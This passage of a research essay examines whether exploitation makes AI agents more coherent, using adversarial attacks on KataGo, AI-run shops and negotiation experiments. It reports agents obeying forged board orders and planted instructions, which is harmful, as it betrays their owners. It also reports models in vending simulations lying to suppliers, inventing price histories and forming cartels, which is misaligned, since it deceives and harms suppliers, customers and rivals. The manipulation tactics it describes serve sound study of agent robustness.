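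Running the same training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a connected ring of stones, called a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. A human in KataGo's place could capture the small group inside the ring first. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

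KataGo plays better when its search makes more visits, which are roughly the positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour a move even on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and a coin toss decides who plays black, the game is worth 0.5 to each side. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo would then mean that its exploitability is at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5.

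Training the adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and a later estimate was 10%. That is still far more computing than a hobbyist with one graphics card could manage.

However, the adversary loses to amateurs. It still won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, with no further training. Those rates are low, but one would expect such a weak player to win none.

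Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, had much more success using the attack against other programs. Pelrine learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it without computer help. *Human games*, a page of game records on the project's website, lists 14 wins in 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server, and wins over KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

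Wu, KataGo's developer, attributes the weakness partly to shortcuts that work for ordinary groups. For example, a group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent can't take away. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by checking who controls the four points diagonally next to it, but this test can fail when the group loops back on itself. People also make this mistake at first, but they usually learn quickly once someone explains it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 post about the Go research, Wu adds that self-play explores ordinary fights reasonably well but produces too few looped groups for the network to learn from.

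### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this weakness could be fixed. They wanted a program that does not make mistakes humans can easily correct, and that adversaries trained with little compute cannot reliably beat. They define "little" relative to the compute used to train the program itself, since anyone with that much compute could train an equally strong program and win half the games.

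#### Hand-made positions

KataGo's developer had already started on the first defence. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from a hand-written position in which the ring attack was under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

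Tseng and colleagues later tested two adversaries against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. A further-trained ring adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The second adversary, whose training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's, won 91% at 512 visits with a new "gift" attack. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but that move would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which a rule called superko forbids. A group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead then survives, which badly damages KataGo's position.

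The developer's comment on *Beyond the Board* describes the weakness behind the gift attack as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The superko rule almost never affects the right move, and in these positions the network's predictions stay the same when the rule changes. More search helps KataGo more against this attack than against rings. Pelrine copied the gift attack by hand too. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's lead in that game made the attack easier to set up, because KataGo doesn't fight very hard for territory when it is ahead.

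In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then took an older ring adversary and trained it against the May network for another 293 processor-days. The retrained adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

#### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

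Many rounds of repairs might work even if one round doesn't, so Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. In the defence rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go. Each defended version soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against.

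The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the ninth defended version at 4,096 visits. An adversary that had never played the intermediate versions learned another ring attack with less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds gave KataGo some protection when it had time to search.

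The defences also seem to have weakened ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues report that the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defended version when both used 4,096 visits. A developer who mainly wants strong play might reasonably leave the defences out. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training the defences.

#### A different network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. A ring can cover half the board, so it was reasonable to suspect that the network couldn't combine information from enough of the board at once. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reached top human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

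The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The adversary's training took more than four times as much compute in total as the new program's, so this is weaker evidence that attacks need little compute, although the further training alone took less than training the program. The program again failed to make captures that an amateur would find, so the convolutional design is evidently not the sole cause of the weakness.

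*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with a network that mixes the two designs. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this network cut the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. Both networks compared had learned from human games, so the result is weak evidence about self-play. The test also used recordings of a known attack, and KataGo's repaired versions did very well against known attacks until someone trained a new one that beat them.

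The table shows how each defence performed against an existing attack and then against one trained specifically to beat it. The compute figures include all of the adversary's earlier training.

| Defence | Win rate of an existing attack | Win rate of a newly trained attack | Cost of the new attack, relative to training the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo in 2022) | – | 97% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
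| Hand-made positions (KataGo in May 2024) | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

### KataGo in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still calls the research problem "unsolved". A ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and in a race with one neighbouring group or several, and the network can fail on some combination of these even after training on many others. The interview may have been recorded well before it was published, since the interviewer guesses that the original attack came out "a year or two ago".

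KataGo has changed a good deal since then. According to its training log, the project added a large new network in April 2026, made its first official release with transformer support in July, and began using transformers for self-play in late August. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. Nobody seems to have published results from training a new adversary against them, so their resistance to attack is unknown. The earlier vision transformer was much weaker and had far less training, but its losses are a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem by itself.

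### Older contrasts from poker and StarCraft

Researchers had other ways to look for weaknesses years before the attack on KataGo. In small games they can compute a strategy's exploitability exactly, and in some larger forms of poker they have used search to find a lower bound. A poker developer may therefore learn how much a strategy could lose before any opponent exploits it. Go, with around 10^172 possible positions, is too large to compute exploitability exactly, and the poker methods rely on shortcuts specific to poker.

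Some poker programs also aim directly at equilibrium, using a method called counterfactual regret minimization. The program tracks how much better each alternative action would have done, which is called the action's regret, and chooses actions with higher regret more often. For example, a player who chose rock against paper lost a point. Scissors would have done 2 points better and paper 1 point better, so in the next round the player picks scissors with probability two thirds and paper with probability one third. The choices in any one round may be badly unbalanced, but in two-player zero-sum games their average over many rounds approaches an equilibrium. Libratus, a program of this kind, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker in the 2010s.

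DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, combined self-play with training against exploiter agents. These agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents and didn't need to play well against anyone else. The main agents then had to learn to beat them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a league of this kind may produce more robust programs than plain self-play, but would take more computing. The nine-round defence in Go was similar but smaller, with one exploiter at a time. Its failure suggests that the exploiters in a league would need to find very different attacks from one another, but it doesn't show that a large and varied league would fail.

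### What the repairs left unchanged

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A player with perfectly consistent preferences can be part of such a cycle. KataGo ranks moves largely by estimated chances of winning, and numbers can't form a cycle, so circular preferences didn't cause its loss.

KataGo's estimates of its chances of winning were wrong. It resembled the player who throws too much rock because of a false belief about the opponent. In some games its estimate swung wildly from move to move before settling on defeat. These swings weren't necessarily a sign of incoherence, because a bettor could profit from them only by knowing which way the estimate was about to move. That would take a better understanding of the position than KataGo had.

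The Go example still tests many of the steps between a possible loss and a change to the agent. The researchers wanted to exploit KataGo and could practise against it as often as they liked. The losses were obvious, and the developer received the game records and retrained the program. Few companies whose purchasing agent overpays for chairs will have such favourable conditions for correcting it. Even so, it took a deliberate research effort to start the process. KataGo was released in 2019 and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did.

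The last step requires a repair to improve choices beyond those that caused the loss, and this step failed. Training on one kind of ring did little to protect KataGo from a slightly different ring, even though a human would see both as the same trick. Wang and colleagues think that much more such training might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues also see some hope in training on a large enough collection of attacks, because defending against any one known attack takes little compute. But Wu describes endless varieties of ring, which suggests this would take a long time.

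Inconsistent preferences may be easier to repair than bad judgement. Changing one ranking breaks a cycle among three brands of chair, but KataGo misjudges more positions than anyone could list. So Go may make coherence pressure look weaker than it would be for an agent with circular preferences. But the case isn't evidence that exploitation makes preferences coherent, because the repairs didn't change KataGo's preferences. Its goal was to win at Go both before and after the attacks, and the retraining gave it no incentive to accept or resist being switched off.

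## AI agents running a shop and trading for people

Unlike a Go program, which has one goal, a shopkeeper has to weigh profit against customers, stock and promises, and could easily end up with circular preferences. In 2025 and 2026, language models ran real shops and traded people's real belongings. Many of their customers tried hard to cheat them, so if AI agents commonly lose money through circular preferences, these trials had a reasonable chance of showing it.

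### A month of running an office shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesalers.

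A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The text from a month of trading would have exceeded that limit, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes, for example on the shop's balance.

The shop lost money. Its worst drop in value began when an employee asked, more or less as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted them prices without doing any research, bought a lot of cubes, and sold them at a loss, even though nobody had tricked it.

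Employees pleaded with Claudius for discount codes, got many of them, and used them to lower prices it had already quoted. Claudius also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It missed easy profits too. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

One employee asked why the shop had a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

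### Why the discount codes came back

Claudius seemed to prefer a shop without discount codes one day and a shop with them a few days later. This doesn't show that it had cyclic preferences, because it may have just changed its mind. The coffee drinker holds all the conflicting preferences at once, and would still hold them after seeing the whole series of offers written out. To establish that Claudius was like this, someone would have had to show it its plan and the cost of the codes, and find that it still went back and forth at its own expense.

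Claudius may have forgotten its plan to stop giving discounts. Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial challenges in the trial, but doesn't report whether the plan was in Claudius's notes when the discount codes returned. If it wasn't, or if Claudius didn't look, Claudius would have handled the next request for a discount as if it had never made the plan.

Pressure from customers probably mattered as well. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to do what people asked. This would explain both decisions, since the employee who argued against the codes was also asking for something. If an agent cares more about pleasing whoever is talking to it than about profit, it could abolish discounts on Monday and restore them on Thursday with the same preferences throughout, so it would be coherent even though it ran the shop very badly.

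On that reading, the shop's owner lost money and the agent got roughly what it wanted. The remedy is to make the agent care more about the owner's profit, which is different from making its preferences consistent. Forgetting and eagerness to please together explain the episode better than a preference cycle does, although nobody ran the test that would settle it.

### New tools and a lenient manager

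Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the shop running and upgraded Claudius, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up from that December. They moved it to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and made sure it could always see what it had paid for each item in stock. They also gave it software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering.

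Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but they were more realistic. Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared, even as it expanded to New York and London. It still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

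So much changed at once that no one can say how much each change helped. But most of the changes gave Claudius better information or made it use the information it had. An agent with circular preferences would still be open to a money pump even if it knew every price exactly, so the improvement suggests that ignorance caused much of the original loss.

Anthropic's other big change was to make a second agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive, with the power to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Afterward, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour Cash also turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius to be lenient with customers.

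However, it approved such requests about eight times as often as it denied them, which implies at least 800 approvals. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On a $20 item, a 25% discount costs the shop $5 but a full refund costs $20, so some of the leniency had only shifted from discounts to more expensive refunds. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive.

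This was a narrow patch, because the new manager restricted one way of being generous without making either agent less inclined to be generous. That isn't very surprising, since both agents ran on the same underlying model. The discounts later became less of a problem, partly because of stricter prompts and partly because customers had begun to get bored of asking for them.

The customers then tried other tricks. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee told Claudius that their entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and Anthropic had to give the job back to Seymour Cash.

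An engineer also proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January. Seymour Cash suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the customer the difference if the price rose, and the customer would pay the shop if it fell. At 80 cents, the top of the range Seymour Cash had found, the shop would have owed $60. A customer who knew more about onions could have made money from this, but the profit wouldn't have been guaranteed. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

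### The newsroom and the forged board documents

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try out the shop in their newsroom. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that Claudius lost more than $1,000 within three weeks, gave away nearly all its stock, and bought the PlayStation for "marketing purposes".

Futurism's *King Claudius* reports that Claudius agreed to an economic experiment in which goods would be free for a few hours. Another staff member then convinced it that charging for goods at any time violated the newspaper's policy, and its prices dropped to zero. Seymour Cash ended the promotion. A staff member responded with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour Cash's powers and halted all for-profit sales. According to The Decoder, both agents accepted the supposed decision without question.

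The false policy and the forged documents were manipulation, and better-organized preferences would have made little difference. A shopkeeper that sensibly ranked the board's orders above its own sales targets would also have stopped charging. The agents lacked a way to find out whether the order really came from the board.

The newsroom trial was harsher than most shops would face, since the customers were journalists who wanted a story and had no fear of the police. But it confirmed that the second phase's repairs worked mainly when customers were honest. Anthropic had found much the same with its own staff. Claudius had become far better at good-faith business but was still easy to trick deliberately.

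### Agents that haggle for their owners

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a classified-ads market in which agents did all the buying and selling. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Their agents then posted adverts and haggled on Slack without asking the employees to approve anything.

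The company ran four copies of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't know which until they had filled in a survey. In that market the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then met to exchange the goods.

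In the mixed markets, people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did worse than people with Opus, who completed about two more deals. Among 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all four markets, Opus got an estimated $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid an estimated $2.45 less when buying. These differences are sizeable because the median price was only $12. For example, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

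Anthropic warns that these figures may overstate the advantage, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones. The price advantage is still fairly convincing, since it appears for both buyers and sellers and in comparisons of identical items.

This was unequal bargaining, like the sale of the £62 desk. Even with Haiku, the bike's owner gained from the sale, assuming they preferred $38 to a broken bike. One purchase may have been worse than no deal, because the agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent didn't know what he owned, so better bargaining would have lowered the price but not prevented the purchase.

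The participants with weaker agents don't seem to have noticed. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. But with so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Participants were also ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, and getting the right items may have mattered more to them than a few dollars.

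Exploitation creates pressure toward coherence only if someone notices a loss and traces it to the agent, and participants here mostly didn't. Anyone who did would have had trouble fixing the problem with instructions. Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices they had set. The obvious fix was to switch to the better model.

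### Shops and cafés without a human manager

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes their usual structure, in which a lead agent makes the decisions, other agents handle purchasing, customers and deliveries, and human employees do the physical work. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling games, tote bags and other household items, opened with an agent called Luna in charge. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported the shop's first problem, overordering. By September it had other problems. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarized a visitor's impressions as no customers, nothing useful, and money disappearing fast.

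An agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, managed a café in Stockholm with a budget of about $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in roughly its first month the café took $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000, some of it on setup. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relayed that Mona also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and staff replied that the eggs would probably explode.

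An economist might call buying the eggs a dominated strategy, since the café would have been better off without them. But Mona hadn't made a cycle of trades. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the repeated orders to the context window, because once an old order no longer fits in it, Mona "completely forgets" having made it. Luna had a similar lapse. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written.

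Running this kind of business is still hard for stronger models. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invented and ran small companies with real money, including one that sold printed funeral programmes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 per company, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Seventy-seven hours is very little time to make a new company profitable, so these losses are weak evidence about the models' business sense and even weaker evidence about their preferences.

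### Better business and worse manners

The office shopkeeper was too nice, and Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2* can help show whether better models are firmer. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers can demand refunds. The model is told that only the final bank balance counts. Andon Labs says the test measures "long-term coherence", meaning staying on task for a long time rather than maximizing expected utility. A second version, the Arena, puts several models' machines in the same place.

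Claude Opus 4.6 did very well in these tests but behaved badly. Inc. reports that it invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with a supplier, organized a price cartel, and steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers while keeping the cheap ones to itself. Results for the next few Claude models suggest a trade-off between earnings and good behavior. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less price-fixing and no such deception, but also lower earnings. A month later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 lied to suppliers, as Opus 4.6 had. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

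Claude Opus 5 then earned more than any earlier Claude model on the benchmark, but treated nearly everyone worse. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 price truces with rivals, while GPT broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. It paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. At one point it recognized that price-fixing could break US competition law, but it later proposed similar schemes.

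Opus 5 was also exploited. The Ukrainian news article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for bottled drinks that cost them $1.50. Once they had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

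Opus 5's loss began when Sol manipulated it with a dishonest promise. The promise also made Opus 5's price predictable, and Sol then played close to a best response to that price. Opus 5 only needed to stop trusting Sol and lower its price, and it did both.

More ruthless agents don't always earn more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer, though it did join price cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three models colluded but all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which kept goods it hadn't paid for, averaged $14,428. Opus 5.5 made up price histories but averaged only $9,235, less than Opus 5.

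A model can improve at business without treating people worse, but several successful models did treat people worse when their instructions rewarded only money. The simulation may exaggerate this tendency because the managers in the test with Sol and Opus 5 never acted on a complaint. A real shop that refused nearly all refunds would face chargebacks from its customers' banks.

These agents look more like single-minded maximizers than Claudius did. Opus 5 would probably refuse a customer who pleads for a refund. This fits the prediction that AI agents will become more coherent, but none of these tests shows that losses from exploitation caused the change. The agents were instructed to maximize a bank balance, and the newer models are better at doing so. If exploitation did contribute, the agents would have learned to guard the money, and they might also be less accommodating to a principal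 who wants to give a refund or stop a profitable scheme.

### Looking for a money pump

None of the documented losses was clearly a money pump.

| Loss | Type | What caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Pricing error | Claudius hadn't researched prices |
| Discounts and free items | Bad bargain, or a gift where the price fell below cost | Eagerness to please, and probably forgetting |
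| Free stock in the newsroom | Manipulation | False claims about company policy and forged orders |
| Lower prices through Haiku | Bad bargain | A weaker negotiator |
| Surplus eggs, gloves and napkins | Waste, with no exploiter | Forgetting and poor judgement |
| Opus 5's lost water sales | Manipulation, then predictable pricing | A rival's false promise |

The metal cube sales come closest to a money pump. Claudius sold the cubes for less than it paid, much like the agent that sells a train ticket at a £10 loss. In principle, a customer could have sold the same cube back to the shop and bought it again. But Claudius was quoting prices without knowing what the cubes cost, so the loss came from missing information rather than from its preferences. The attempt to buy gold bars below market value relied on the same lack of information.

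These trials would probably have missed a preference cycle if there had been one. Finding it would have taken a series of offers like the coffee waiter's, and no customer had a reason to make them, because Anthropic employees could get a tungsten cube by asking politely and journalists could get a PlayStation by telling a persuasive story.

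## Controlled experiments on negotiating agents

In a laboratory market, researchers set the lowest price the agent should accept and the highest price the customer would pay, which nobody knows exactly in a real shop. They can then tell whether a deal was worse than walking away and, if it wasn't, how the two sides shared the gain. The results already matter to some large companies, because Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers (MIT Sloan, 2026).

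### Coffee beans and rising seas

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that Microsoft researchers built with one buyer and one seller. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Each tries to maximize the total value of its cash and beans, and they have five turns to make offers, accept one or walk away. Any price between $4 and $8 a bean benefits both. If the seller sells all ten beans for $3 each, it gets $30 for beans it values at $40 and loses $10.

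GPT-5 first played both roles in 1,000 negotiations without special tactics. None ended in a deal that left either side worse off than having no deal.

The researchers then had a language model invent tactics for the buyer, using 2,500 Wikipedia articles as inspiration. The model wrote about 12 tactics per article, or roughly 30,000 in total. An article on activation functions, a component of neural networks, inspired a buyer who says its wallet has hit a mathematical limit and cannot pay more than $3 a bean. An article on Aboriginal Australians, which mentions rising seas that cut people off from the mainland, inspired a buyer who tells the seller that it is stranded on "Zero Cash Island" and offers $5 for its beans as a rescue boat.

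When GPT-5 used these tactics as the buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, and GPT-5 as the seller did so in 0.5%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, sold at a loss in 17.1% and sometimes lost nearly everything it had.

The tactics probably did some harm to GPT-5. If it sold at a loss 0.5% of the time without them, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 baseline negotiations. The harm to Qwen3-4B is harder to judge, because the article reports a baseline only for GPT-5, and a small model may make bad deals even without the tactics.

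Huang and colleagues suggest that the tactics worked because they were unfamiliar. Models learn about manipulation from human writing, human judgements of what counts as a threat, and testers who try the attacks they can think of. All three mostly cover tricks that work on people. The models recognized standard bargaining moves, such as appeals to authority, and held firm on price. But few people would fall for the wallet story, so training contains few examples of anyone resisting it, and a helpful model may play along.

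This is plausible, but the article gives no loss rates for the standard moves, so it isn't clear how much unfamiliarity matters. Another experiment suggests that ordinary attacks can also work.

### An opponent that learns what pays

An average over 30,000 tactics can understate the danger from a persistent opponent, who would drop the tactics that failed and reuse the rest. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) tested opponents that improve in this way. A program wrote variations of an attacker's instructions, played each against the target model, kept the most profitable, and repeated the process. It had no examples of attacks, and its only feedback was the attacker's profit.

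In one game, two players divide 100 points. If they agree on a split, 30 points are deducted from each player's share. If they don't, both get nothing. A deal is therefore worth 40 points in total, and a player offered less than 30 should refuse. Before the search, the attacker gained about 20 points a game, as it would from an even split. Afterwards, it gained an average of 65 against the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which lost 25 points a game, as if it had accepted 5 of the 100 points every time.

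All six target models lost points on average. GPT-5.2 lost 13.1 points a game, although it didn't accept every bad offer. The two players' gains add up to 40 when they agree, but their combined gains averaged only 26 in these games, so GPT-5.2 seems to have made a deal in about two thirds of them and lost about 20 points per deal. There were only 20 games per model, but the losses are too large to be explained by chance.

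The attackers mostly used urgency, invented constraints and false statements about the rules. One told its target that a player's gain was the total minus that player's share, which would make an offer of 25 worth 75. The target could have checked this against its instructions. These messages were less exotic than the Zero Cash Island story but did much more damage, although the games differ too much for a direct comparison. GPT-5's 0.5% is best read as its loss rate against tactics that nobody had selected for success.

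### Customers who take the first offer

The coffee-bean market is a simplified version of one that Microsoft built earlier. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase satisfied a customer only if it included every item and amenity requested, and a satisfied request was worth twice its average price. Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average. Getting both for $11 leaves the customer $11 better off, but paying $11 for the flautas at a restaurant without outdoor seating leaves the customer $11 worse off.

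When the shopping agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary keyword search, increasing the number of results from three to a hundred reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers also let businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or planted instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to all these tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but sometimes followed the more forceful planted instructions. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much easier to manipulate, and often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it used planted instructions.

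Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its prices.

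The customers lost out because their agents stopped comparing offers too soon. Accepting the first decent offer could be coherent for an agent that dislikes waiting, but these agents were told to find the lowest price that met the customer's needs, and nothing suggested that the customers were in a hurry.

### Strong bargainers against weak ones

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate with each other over electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller. The seller knew the wholesale cost and was told never to sell below it, while the buyer had a budget it was not allowed to exceed. Budgets ranged from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail, so in some negotiations the only correct outcome was no deal.

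When DeepSeek-R1, a strong bargainer, bought from GPT-3.5, it paid 14.1% less on average than when it bought from another copy of itself. When GPT-3.5 bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid about 2.1% more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer would have. Most of these differences came from deals that were worse for GPT-3.5 but still left both sides better off.

Going over budget or selling below cost is more serious. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%, even without elaborate stories to confuse it. This makes it more likely that some of Qwen3-4B's losses on coffee beans were ordinary mistakes. More capable models generally did better, but OpenAI's o3, the best bargainer overall, went over budget in 2.7% of cases, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did so in 0.4%. A buyer that exceeds its budget has also disobeyed its principal, so better obedience would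 have prevented these losses.

Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price above retail. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never did this. But across all the models, discounts shrank as budgets grew, by nearly nine percentage points from the smallest budget to the largest. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price has to get a discount to buy anything.

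Newer models also differ widely in bargaining skill. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models trade an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a strong seller but a weak buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles. In a separate game about dividing a pot, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept most of the pot, an average of 83.35 units, against GPT-4.1 mini.

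Ríos and colleagues also report strong anchoring, in which an opening number pulls later judgements towards it. In 100 negotiations between copies of the same model, the correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correlation of 1 would mean that a higher opening price always led to a higher final price.

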